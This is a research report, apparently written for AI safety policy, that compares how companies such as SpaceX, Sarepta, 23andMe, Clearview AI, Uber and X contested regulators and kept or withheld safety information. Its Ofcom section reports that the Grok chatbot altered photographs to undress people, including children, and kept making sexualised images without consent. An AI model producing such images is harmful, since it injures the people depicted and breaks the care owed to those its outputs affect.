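The FAA lost more people in February 2025, when DOGE dismissed about 400 probationary employees, including aviation safety assistants and maintenance mechanics, according to a timeline by the Revolving Door Project (2026), which campaigns against corporate influence in government. The head of the launch office also took an early-retirement offer. The cuts reached many agencies that had no dispute with Musk, so they are poor evidence of retaliation, but they left a stretched regulator with fewer experienced staff.

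No one has disclosed what happened to the fines. In April 2025, a memo from Senator Blumenthal's office still counted them among the penalties that Musk's companies faced. Blumenthal and Senator Warren are both Democrats who oppose Musk, and Warren's office counted more than 40 matters as stalled when agencies had merely taken no public action on them for several months. SpaceX may have paid the fines, settled them or escaped them altogether. A payment could have gone unannounced, since Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing had paid the FAA a much larger penalty without any announcement.

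When Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, exploded over the Caribbean in January 2025, air traffic controllers closed the airspace for 86 minutes and at least 20 planes turned suddenly to avoid the debris. Another Starship exploded within three months. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that the FAA temporarily grounded the rocket after the January explosion, but neither the agency nor Duffy tried to suspend or revoke its licence. SpaceX still had to satisfy the agency after a failure. *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the FAA closed an inquiry into a failed booster return in July 2026, before the next test flight. It is impossible to tell whether a company without Musk's connections would have met more resistance.

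SpaceX also continued to give federal agencies safety information, reporting after each explosion where it estimated the debris had fallen. Neither the company nor the agencies released the data, so airline passengers and outside engineers could not check how close the debris had come to aircraft.

### Defiance, defect and missing information

Chrysler's consent order came 25 months after its refusal, just outside the two-year period used for the others.

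| Firm | What it contested | How | What the regulator did within two years | Information afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler, 2013 | Recall of 2.7 million Jeeps | Public refusal, then a compromise | Accepted a smaller recall; $105 million penalty and a monitor soon after | Admitted under-reporting deaths and injuries |
| Takata, 2014 | National airbag recall | Refusal and a challenge to NHTSA's authority | Daily fine, recall of about 34 million inflators, consent order | Disclosure under a monitor |
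| ARC, 2023 | Recall of tens of millions of inflators | Refusal and formal objections | Special Order and two initial decisions, then more investigation | Answers to legal demands |
| Cruise, 2023 | Charge that it hid the dragging | Incomplete account and public denial | Suspension of permits, small fines | Fuller reports, but soon no robotaxi service |
| Tesla, 2023 | Findings on Autopilot | Recall under protest | New investigations | Late data, suspected under-reporting |
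| SpaceX, 2024 | $633,009 in fines | Attack on motives, threat to sue, appeal to Congress | No announced result; licence stayed in force | Debris data for the government only |

Open refusal did not reliably lead to harsher penalties. ARC held out longest and has received no penalty, while Cruise never openly refused anything and lost its permits within a month. The number of deaths explains more of the difference. Takata's inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and ARC's have killed one, though both recall disputes involved tens of millions of inflators and largely the same regulator. But deaths do not explain every case, because Cruise's car killed nobody.

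The firms that ended up under consent orders, Chrysler, Takata and Cruise, had also all failed to tell regulators things they were legally required to report. NHTSA has published no such finding against ARC. On this evidence, a firm can argue with a regulator at fairly low risk as long as it tells the regulator what it knows.

The law explains part of this pattern, because NHTSA may fine a company for a missing report but not for refusing a recall. An agency that wants to punish defiance will therefore look for missing reports, and may find them at most large companies if it looks hard enough. Honda's 2015 fine suggests that NHTSA also punished missing reports when it had no dispute with the company. A fair test would compare how often NHTSA audits the records of firms that have refused a recall with how often it audits those of similar firms that have not, but no one has published that comparison.

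## Medicine regulators challenged in public, in court and in Congress

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, whereas carmakers certify their own cars. The company also needs the agency's approval for its next product and for most label changes to its current one, so it has strong reasons to avoid an open fight.

In four disputes, companies fought a medicine regulator. Sarepta, which makes gene therapies, refused an FDA request in July 2025 but complied three days later. 23andMe, which sells genetic tests to the public, stopped answering the FDA in 2013, lost its main product and later won permission to sell much of it again. A drug salesman and the drugmaker Amarin persuaded judges that the FDA's limits on promotion violated free speech. Drug wholesalers, which supply pharmacies, fought the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) over opioids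 and backed a law that narrowed the agency's emergency powers.

### Sarepta's three-day refusal

Sarepta's Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that wastes the muscles. A virus, given in a single infusion, delivers a gene for a shortened version of the protein that patients lack. The FDA had fully approved Elevidys for patients who could still walk. It had given accelerated approval for those who could not, which depended on a later trial confirming a benefit. By July 2025, four patients had died after receiving Sarepta's gene therapies.

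| Patient | Product | Cause of death | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy who could not walk | Elevidys | Acute liver failure | Public in March 2025 |
| Boy who could not walk | Elevidys | Acute liver failure | Public in June 2025 |
| Man of 51 who could not walk | Experimental therapy for another muscular dystrophy | Acute liver failure | FDA on 3 July, press on 17 July |
| Boy of 8 in Brazil | Elevidys | Not related to Elevidys, the FDA concluded | FDA in June, public in late July |

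After the second death, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys to American patients who could not walk, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta reports 2nd death after DMD gene therapy Elevidys*. The company told the FDA about the third death but left it out of an update to investors on 16 July. The press reported the death the next evening, and on 18 July analysts complained to the chief executive, Doug Ingram, that he had withheld the news from them. BioPharma Dive quotes him calling the death "neither material nor relevant" to what the company had announced.

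Later that day, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The agency had known of the third death for 15 days but acted one day after the public learned of it. This timing fits Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's finding that the FDA acts faster when press coverage is critical, although 15 days is also a reasonable time to review a death.

In a letter to patients and families, Sarepta (2025) said it had declined because there was no new safety information about patients who could walk. It argued that families and their doctors should make the choice, and noted that almost 1,000 patients had received the therapy. It also complained that it first learned of the FDA's plan from the media. If so, the FDA's side helped make the dispute public before the company could answer in private.

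Sarepta had a serious argument, since all three patients who died of liver failure had been unable to walk. But the experimental therapy used the same type of virus as Elevidys, so the FDA had reason to ask whether other patients were also in danger. On the day Sarepta refused, the FDA also halted the company's trials in the other muscular dystrophy and withdrew a special status it had given the company's virus technology. It gave safety reasons for both steps, and the halted trials included the one in which the third patient had died. It is impossible to tell whether the FDA would have done all this on the same day if Sarepta had agreed to stop.

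Removing an approved medicine against its maker's wishes can be slow, so the FDA usually asks the company to withdraw it, and companies almost always agree. AP's *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* (2025) called Sarepta's refusal to suspend shipments of Elevidys "extremely unusual" and reported that it had alarmed investors. Sarepta agreed to pause shipments on the evening of Monday 21 July. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reported that the company cited the need for a good working relationship with the regulator. In Scholz's terms, Sarepta had a reason to cooperate because it would deal with the FDA many more times.

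### The FDA's reversal and the new label

On 28 July the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. An investigation with the Brazilian authorities had found that the boy's death in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). But Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* pointed out that the FDA had based its request for a pause on the other three deaths, and its new announcement did not explain why they no longer justified one. Patients' families had objected strongly to the pause. The FDA promised to keep listening to them, which suggests that their opposition influenced its decision.

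Vinay Prasad, the official who oversaw gene therapies, left the agency within two days of the reversal. Bloomberg's *FDA’s Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025) describes a campaign against him by conservative commentators, including Laura Loomer and the former senator Rick Santorum. A company can benefit from such a campaign without organising it. Cohrs Zhang (2025) reported in *Ousted vaccine regulator Vinay Prasad to return to FDA* that Prasad was back by the second week of August, at the FDA's request. Biotechnology shares rose in March 2026 on news that he would leave again, according to Bloomberg's *FDA Vaccine Chief Vinay Prasad Set to Leave Post Next Month* (2026). By then he had also overruled his scientific staff on other products, so the Sarepta dispute was only one of the industry's grievances.

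In November 2025, while Prasad was in office, the FDA approved a new label for Sarepta's treatment. It no longer covers patients who cannot walk, and it carries a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent type, about fatal liver failure. Doctors should test patients' livers every week for at least three months, and patients should stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months. Sarepta must also follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year.

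The new label gave each side something it wanted. It limited Elevidys to patients who could walk, as the FDA had told Sarepta it should on 18 July. Sarepta kept its approval for those patients, whom it had refused to stop supplying. The two sides fought publicly over a temporary pause, which lasted a week. The decision about the label took longer and followed the evidence on who had died.

Later that month the FDA allowed a trial in which patients who cannot walk take the immune-suppressing drug sirolimus before and after an infusion of Elevidys. The trial will test whether sirolimus reduces liver injury, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces FDA Approval to Begin ENDEAVOR Cohort 8 Dosing* (2025). In August 2026 Sarepta (2026) expected to finish enrolling patients by the end of the year and to have 12-week results in early 2027.

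Elevidys brought in $898.7 million in 2025, or about $225 million a quarter (Sarepta, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it brought in $98.1 million, a drop Sarepta blamed on the narrower label. Ingram retired in July 2026. Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, noted that the company had lost most of its market value in two years and faced new competitors. The deaths would probably have caused most of this damage even if Sarepta had agreed to the pause at once.

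### 23andMe's silence and return

23andMe ignored the FDA while advertising the product in dispute, though it never denounced the agency. Its $99 saliva test gave customers reports on more than 200 diseases and traits. In 2010 the FDA told the company that the test was a medical device and needed clearance. 23andMe applied in 2012 but did not supply the studies the agency asked for. In May 2013 it stopped communicating with the FDA, and that summer it launched a national television campaign.

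In a warning letter dated 22 November 2013, the FDA said its staff had tried to help the company through more than 14 meetings and hundreds of emails, and ordered it to stop marketing the test. FDA officials worried that a false result for a BRCA mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, could lead a healthy woman to have surgery. They also worried that customers might change their doses of medicine without seeing a doctor.

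23andMe's chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, admitted that the company had fallen behind and had not communicated well. In December it stopped giving health reports to new customers but kept selling ancestry reports. It hired regulatory specialists and began again with a single test, for a gene that causes Bloom syndrome, a rare disorder that children get only if both parents carry the gene. To get the test authorised, the company had to show that it was accurate and that ordinary people could understand the results.

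The FDA authorised that test in February 2015, 15 months after the warning letter. In 2017 it authorised reports on the genetic risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's, and in 2018 a report on three BRCA mutations. The approvals helped other firms too, because in 2015 the FDA moved to exempt similar carrier tests from advance review.

The relationship recovered because the FDA had asked for specific studies and 23andMe could run them. The company also had little choice, since the agency controlled access to the American market for its health reports. One case is not enough to tell how often companies recover like this.

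### Free speech and drug promotion

American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has not approved, which is called off-label use, but drug companies have not been free to promote such uses. The law restricts this promotion indirectly, by banning the sale of "misbranded" drugs. A drug is misbranded if its label lacks adequate directions for its intended use. If a salesman recommends a sleep drug for chronic pain, prosecutors can argue that pain has become an intended use and that the label has no directions for it.

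Prosecutors used this theory against Alfred Caronia, a salesman for the narcolepsy drug Xyrem. A doctor working with investigators had recorded him promoting it for other conditions. In December 2012 a federal appeals court threw out his conviction by two votes to one. The majority held that the government had in effect prosecuted him for his words. Since doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem off-label, the majority saw little safety benefit in keeping truthful information about those uses from doctors. The dissenting judge feared the ruling would undermine the whole system of drug approval, because a company that can promote any use has less reason to run the trials that approval requires.

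The ruling bound courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the government did not appeal it to the Supreme Court. Amarin then asked a judge in New York to apply the ruling to it before any prosecution. The FDA had approved the company's fish-oil drug, Vascepa, for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood. A trial showed that Vascepa also lowered more moderate levels, but the FDA refused to approve that use because other studies had cast doubt on whether lowering them prevented heart attacks.

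Amarin sued in May 2015 for the right to tell doctors about the trial, and won a preliminary order in August. In a March 2016 settlement, the FDA accepted that Amarin could make truthful and non-misleading statements about the unapproved use. Amarin could also submit up to two proposed communications a year for FDA review before using them. The company had followed the FDA's rules while it sued, accused nobody of bad faith and disclosed the trial data it relied on. In 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk in some patients, after a large trial found fewer heart attacks and strokes. This is only weak evidence against the dissenting judge's fear, because Amarin had begun that trial before either ruling.

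The FDA's enforcement against drug advertising fell over these years. The office that polices it sent about 50 formal warning letters and milder "untitled" letters in 2010, fewer than 30 in 2012, and about 10 a year from 2014 to 2016. The first part of the fall came before the Caronia ruling, so the ruling cannot have caused it. The ruling may have contributed to the second part by making officials cautious, but there are several other possible explanations. Drug companies had paid billions of dollars to settle off-label cases, including $3 billion from GlaxoSmithKline in 2012, and may have cleaned up their advertising. The office may also have shifted effort toward advising companies before they published.

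The content of the letters is another reason to doubt that the rulings explain much. Most accused companies of false claims or of playing down risks, and neither ruling protected misleading speech. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced thousands of letters to drug companies about misleading advertising, and about 100 orders to stop particular advertisements. The rulings still stood, so the FDA had kept the power to police misleading claims even in the years when it seldom used it.

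### The opioid distributors and the 2016 law

Distributors need a DEA registration to handle opioids and must report suspicious orders from pharmacies. If the DEA finds an imminent danger to public health, it can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops a company's shipments before any hearing. A wholesaler that can't ship for even a few weeks can lose customers permanently.

In February 2012 the DEA issued such an order against a warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, owned by Cardinal Health, one of the three largest distributors. Cardinal sued, arguing that it had already cut off the suspect pharmacies and that there was no imminent danger. A judge refused to block the order, and in May Cardinal accepted a two-year suspension of the warehouse's controlled-drug shipments. The dispute was over one decision and did not change the DEA's powers.

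The industry also lobbied Congress to change the standard. The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which President Obama signed in April 2016, defined "imminent danger" for the first time. The DEA now had to show a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse. The law also let companies facing the loss of their registration submit a plan to correct their faults. Its supporters argued that the old wording left honest companies uncertain and could interrupt the supply of medicines to patients in pain. The bill passed both houses without a recorded vote, and the Justice Department and the DEA did not block the final version.

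The new definition is especially hard to meet against a distributor, because weeks may pass between a warehouse shipping pills to a pharmacy and anyone misusing them. A pharmacy's customer may take too many the same night. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued in a 2017 law review article that the new definition made suspending a distributor or manufacturer nearly impossible. He may have overstated this, since the threat only has to involve drug abuse, which is easier to predict than a death.

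The law cannot explain the sharp fall in suspension orders, which happened before it took effect, though it may have made it harder for the number to recover. The Washington Post counted 65 orders in fiscal 2011 and 9 in fiscal 2014, a fall of 86%. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA rarely used the orders between 2013 and 2017, a period that includes more than a year after the law took effect.

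Former DEA officials blamed the agency's lawyers, who they said had begun to demand much stronger evidence before approving a case. Joseph Rannazzisi, who ran the DEA's work on diverted medicines until 2015, linked this caution to industry pressure. The agency said that many of the earlier orders had closed "pill mills", clinics and pharmacies that sold opioids almost openly, that Florida had shut many of these down by 2012, and that the remaining cases involved larger companies and took longer to build. Both explanations could be true. Fewer pill mills would mean fewer orders against doctors and pharmacies, but would not explain reluctance to act against a large distributor that kept filling suspicious drug orders.

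In 2014 two of the bill's House sponsors, Tom Marino and Marsha Blackburn, accused Rannazzisi of trying to intimidate Congress and asked for an investigation of him. He lost his post the next year. After he told his story to The Washington Post and the television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2017, Marino withdrew as President Trump's nominee to lead national drug policy.

The DEA applied the new standard in May 2018, when it suspended Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana distributor. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order within days, and the DEA withdrew it and pursued the company through the slower hearing process. One case is not enough to tell whether the order would have survived under the old wording. The law did not stop states and local governments from suing distributors, the three largest of which later agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years.

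### Contesting a decision or changing the agency's powers

| Challenger | What it sought | What it got | What the agency could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarepta | To keep shipping Elevidys to patients who could walk | A one-week pause, then a narrower label | Everything it could do before |
| 23andMe | Sales without the studies the FDA wanted | A ban on new health reports, then authorisations | Everything it could do before |
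| Caronia and Amarin | Freedom to promote unapproved uses truthfully | A reversed conviction and a settlement | Still punish misleading claims |
| Opioid distributors | A stricter test for emergency suspensions | The 2016 law | Suspend only on stronger proof |

Sarepta and 23andMe each fought the FDA over one product, and later evidence could settle each dispute. The agency could let Sarepta resume shipments of Elevidys and then tighten the label, and it could authorise 23andMe's tests once the company had run the necessary studies. Neither dispute changed what the FDA could demand from other firms.

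The 2016 law applied to every distributor, including any that was knowingly supplying criminals. Its new standard therefore protects the worst companies in the industry as well as the sympathetic ones that supporters of such a law can point to, careful companies that a vague standard has treated unfairly. The law is also harder to reverse than an agency decision. The FDA reversed its decision on Elevidys in ten days, while the DEA needs an act of Congress to get its old standard back. The free-speech rulings also affected more than the people who brought the cases, and only judges can reverse them.

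Changes in an agency's powers are easy to miss in enforcement statistics. An emergency power matters most in the rare case where waiting for a hearing would lead to deaths, and in settlements that companies accept because the agency might use it. Counts of suspension orders don't measure either effect, so the low numbers in both the two years before and the two years after April 2016 don't show that the law did nothing.

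Narrowing an agency's powers is sometimes justified. Courts exist partly to decide whether a regulator has gone too far, and Amarin had a reasonable claim that doctors should be able to hear accurate trial results. The law did not define "imminent danger" before 2016. A better law might have defined it while making clear that the DEA could act against a warehouse without proving when a particular pill would harm someone.

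The attacks on Prasad and Rannazzisi targeted officials rather than the law. Removing an official changes no statute, but it can make successors more cautious. An AI safety institute has few legal powers to lose, so attacks on its officials are the more serious risk.

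## Online and data companies that defied regulators

Unlike a new medicine, a website can reach people in a country without a regulator's approval. If the company behind it has no office, staff or bank account there, it can defy the regulator simply by not answering. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, has largely done this in the European Union. Uber could not ignore its regulator in London, because it needed a licence to operate there. X, the social network that Elon Musk bought as Twitter in 2022, has sued regulators, Musk has insulted them, and the American government has taken X's side. X has still given regulators much of the information they demanded.

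### Uber's London licence

On 22 September 2017 Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's taxis and minicabs, refused to renew Uber's licence. TfL objected to how Uber reported serious crimes and arranged drivers' medical certificates and criminal-record checks. It was also dissatisfied with Uber's explanation of Greyball, software that could hide the real app from officials and so prevent them from catching drivers who broke the rules.

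Uber's London manager replied that Transport for London and the mayor had given in to a few people who wanted to restrict consumer choice, and hundreds of thousands of people signed the company's petition. Three days after the refusal, Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, published an apology for the company's mistakes but still planned to appeal. Uber could legally keep operating in the meantime.

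By the hearing in June 2018, Uber accepted that TfL had been right to refuse it a licence. It had put independent directors on its British board and begun reporting serious incidents to the police itself. The chief magistrate gave it a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years. The conditions included an independent report on its compliance every six months. Uber also paid £425,000 towards TfL's costs.

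Khosrowshahi had taken over only weeks before the refusal and was trying to repair Uber's reputation in many places, so the threat to the licence may not fully explain the apology. The threat better explains the reports, since Uber could not have kept its London business without them. Because the licence was short, Uber soon had to apply to TfL again. In November 2019 TfL again refused to renew the licence because unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. A court restored the licence in 2020.

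### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview built its database by copying billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking data protection law. France added €5.2 million in 2023, or €100,000 a day for 52 days, because Clearview had not shown that it obeyed an order to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it held. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and none of the four authorities has announced collecting any of it.

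Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. This also means it has few assets there that regulators could seize, and no sales there that it could lose. The Dutch authority said it would look at whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, which could at least make it awkward for them to visit Europe. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, saying the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

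In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, and Clearview appealed. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, reasoning that Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies, whose activities British data protection law did not cover. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that ruling. It held that this exemption for foreign agencies' activities protects foreign governments, not a private company selling to them, and that Clearview's collection of photographs counted as monitoring people's behaviour in Britain. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

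The British ruling gives regulators a stronger claim to authority over firms that collect residents' data from abroad, but it does not help them recover fines. European officials still have to rely on Clearview to tell them whether it has deleted anyone's photographs.

Clearview has been more compliant at home. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 a judge approved a second settlement, which gave the people in the photographs a claim to 23% of the company's value because the company could not afford a large cash payment. Clearview could not realistically ignore American courts, because they had power over its assets and its owners.

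### Thirty-one questions from Australia

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, can order a platform to report how it protects its users. On 22 February 2023 she sent Twitter 31 questions about child sexual abuse material. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026) records that the company replied on the 29 March deadline but left some questions blank and answered others only in part. Inman Grant's office listed the gaps a week later, and the company dealt with them on 5 May.

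Australia's eSafety commissioner fined X A$610,500 over its answers to about 25 questions in a transparency notice, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's X loses Australia child protection compliance lawsuit*. Instead of paying, X went to court, arguing that the commissioner had addressed the notice to Twitter, Inc., which had merged into X Corp. two weeks before the deadline. X lost on this point in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. In May 2026 X admitted the breach and agreed to a penalty of A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards the regulator's costs.

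The regulator had received X's further answers three years before the case ended. The lawsuits were about whether X had been obliged to answer and what it owed for answering late. By fighting, X ended up paying A$139,500 more than the original fine, plus its own lawyers' fees, but delayed payment by more than two years. The judge wanted a penalty large enough that X, which Musk had bought for $44 billion, would not treat it as "simply a cost of doing business", but the legal maximum was A$687,500.

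The judge also sealed X's answers because they described how it detects abuse material and could have helped offenders avoid detection. A company can give a regulator a lot of safety information that the public never sees, sometimes for good reason.

X has won on other points. In August 2026 the Federal Court ruled that X, as a social media service, did not also have to follow a safety standard written for messaging services. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026) reports that the commissioner feared companies would choose which rules applied to them, but the court said the law already determined how a service is classified. X remained under the industry code for social media. The case was an ordinary dispute over a statute, and it clarified which rules X must follow.

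### The campaign against the commissioner

Inman Grant became a target in April 2024, when she ordered X to remove footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid the video from users in Australia but would not remove it worldwide. Musk called her the "censorship commissar" in a post to his 196 million followers. The BBC's *'These aren't just words'* reports that she received death threats and that strangers published private information about her children. A Columbia University report counted almost 74,000 posts about her on X before the court proceedings, most of them negative, hateful or threatening.

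She dropped the case in June 2024. The abuse may have played a part, but a judge had already refused to extend a temporary order against X, reasoning that Australia should not decide what people in other countries could watch. X had a strong argument on that point and could have made it without Musk attacking her.

Silicon UK's *Australian Official Received Death Threats After Musk Criticism* quotes Inman Grant as saying that receiving the threats "actually emboldens me". Her office pursued the transparency case for two more years and won, which is consistent with her statement. But an official under attack has good reason to sound undaunted, and nobody has measured whether her staff avoided other disputes or whether good candidates for such posts decided against them. Security services had also advised her not to travel to the United States, where many of the companies she regulates are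 based.

In November 2025 Jim Jordan, chair of the US House Judiciary Committee, asked Australia's internet regulator to testify. He called her a "noted zealot for global takedowns" in a letter quoted in the BBC's *US congress calls Australia's internet regulator to testify*. X still admitted its breach six months later.

Australia's government has since proposed giving her more powers. In July 2026 X told a Senate committee that the plans were "in clear conflict" with international legal principles. According to Ammon News' *Musk's X says Australia social media ban crackdown undermines international law* (2026), the plans would widen her right to demand documents and double a maximum fine to A$99 million, which is 144 times the limit in the transparency case. The government wants the powers mainly to enforce its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, so they are not simply a response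 to X, but the company's resistance has not led Australia to demand less information from it.

### The European fine and the American response

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It found that X's blue tick misled users because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. It also found that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. These last two faults kept outsiders from checking the platform for fraud and manipulation.

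The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on the American people. X accused the Commission of misusing a posting tool and closed its advertising account. On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and the other four ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

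The Commission did not withdraw the fine, and on 26 January 2026 it opened a new investigation of X over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February. French police searched X's office in France the same month, and Newsday reported in May that prosecutors were seeking charges against Musk and X.

American pressure may still have had an effect that is hard to see. The Commission published its preliminary findings on the blue tick, the archive and researchers' access in July 2024, then took almost 17 months to reach a decision. It may have been careful, or waiting for a better moment in its trade talks with Washington. The visa bans could also do harm without changing any Commission decision, because regulators rely on campaigners and researchers for evidence, and researchers who often work in the United States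 now have a reason to keep quiet about American platforms.

### Ofcom and the Grok images

The British case began around the new year, when users were getting Grok's account on X to alter photographs to undress people, including children, and the images spread across the platform. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) reported in February that it had contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw.

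Musk called the British government "fascist" and accused ministers of wanting "any excuse for censorship", Fortune (2026) reported. xAI answered the magazine's request for comment with an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style X ban", according to City AM's *Trump official warns UK on ‘Russia-style’ X ban after Grok row*.

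X, by contrast, said by 15 January that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but continued its investigation, and sent its first legally binding demands for information the following week. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) states that the regulator has used its formal powers to gather "an extensive amount of information". It does not state how promptly or fully X answered, but Ofcom has announced no penalty for a failure to do so. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not responding to an information request, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks.

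In February and March, Ofcom's researchers also tested X and Grok using their own accounts and devices, which gave Ofcom evidence that X could not withhold. Digital Policy Alert describes this as a behavioural audit. Any safety body can test a product this way once it is on sale, but cannot do so with an unreleased AI model.

Ofcom found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X. The company fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the child protection part of the case, reserving the right to return to it, and concentrated on illegal content. An agency following Scholz's strategy, in which a regulator eases off once a firm complies, would do much the same, but so would an agency without the staff to pursue everything. By early December, almost eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding.

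### X's first quarterly report

X showed the clearest sign of cooperation in a separate dispute over terrorist material and illegal hate speech. On 15 May 2026 it made public commitments, which Ofcom (2026) accepted. X would take no more than 24 hours on average to review material that British users reported as illegal, and would review at least 85% of it within 48 hours. It would also block British access to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations, consult experts about its reporting system, and send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

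Good Law Project, a campaign group that had complained about X, wrote that the company had "buckled" under the threat of huge fines and an investigation. Ofcom credited "intensive engagement". The two accounts are compatible, because the possibility of such fines can put pressure on a company even if the regulator rarely mentions them.

The campaigners also wrote that X had promised to remove reported material within those times, but X had promised only to review it and may decide to leave it up. The targets also allow long delays. If X received 100 reports and reviewed 85 of them after 6 hours and the other 15 after five days, the average would be (85 × 6 + 15 × 120) / 100, or 23.1 hours, and X would meet both targets.

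X submitted its first report on time for publication in October, when Ofcom (2026) announced that it had received the report. According to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, the company had met its targets, and reviews seemed faster than evidence from earlier in the year had suggested. Ofcom planned to check the figures with its own tests. It still doubted that X was removing illegal material effectively and had heard mixed accounts of whether X was continuing its work with outside experts.

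This is good evidence that a company can supply safety information while its owner is fighting the government. The information is limited, however, because X produced the figures itself and they measure what it had agreed to improve. They show little about how much illegal material users never report. Some of the evidence on unreported material came from outside groups, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose chief executive was one of the five people on the American visa list.

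The flow of information also did not settle whether Grok was safe. According to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that the chatbot was still generating banned content. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented.

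### Why some companies answered

| Company and regulator | What the company could lose locally | Safety information it gave | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, TfL | Its licence | Independent reports every six months | £425,000 in costs |
| Clearview, EU authorities | Almost nothing | Little or none | €95.7 million in fines, no announced collection |
| X, eSafety | Users and advertisers | Further answers five weeks late | A$750,000 with costs |
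| X, European Commission | Users, advertisers and offices | Too little for researchers, the Commission found | €120 million fine, which X challenged |
| X, Ofcom | Users and advertisers | Evidence under formal powers, quarterly data | No fine by early December 2026 |

A legal power to demand data was not enough by itself to make companies supply it. The French authority had this power but could not make Clearview comply. Ofcom had the same problem with 4chan, an American message board with no British office, under the law that also applies to X. In October 2025 it fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests, with a further £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and it joined another website in suing Ofcom in an American court. X, which had far more British users and advertising revenue at stake, supplied data.

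A licence gives a regulator the most influence, because the company has to renew it. Uber, which needed a licence from TfL, gave it regular reports on its whole operation, whereas X gave Ofcom figures on a few agreed targets. But few countries license websites, and a government that did so could easily abuse the power.

American protection affected regulators' access to information less than the publicity around it suggested. X had more protection than any other company discussed here, and it still answered Australia's questions and sent Ofcom its report. Protection may do more to reduce penalties, as political ties did in the EPA data. Ofcom's eventual decision on Grok will be a better test of this than its requests for data, but it will still be hard to interpret, since a light penalty could also reflect weak evidence or X fixing the problems quickly.

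The wording of the law also limited what Ofcom could investigate. The Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X, but it does not generally cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user in private, unless the image is pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, though it kept questioning xAI about the risks and considered a case over age checks. xAI has since blocked pornography in the app for users with British internet addresses, but anyone can evade the block with software that disguises their location. In June 2026 Jess Asato, a member of parliament, sued xAI over sexual images of her. In *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the case the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is liable for what its tool generates.

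## AI developers, safety institutes and governments since 2023

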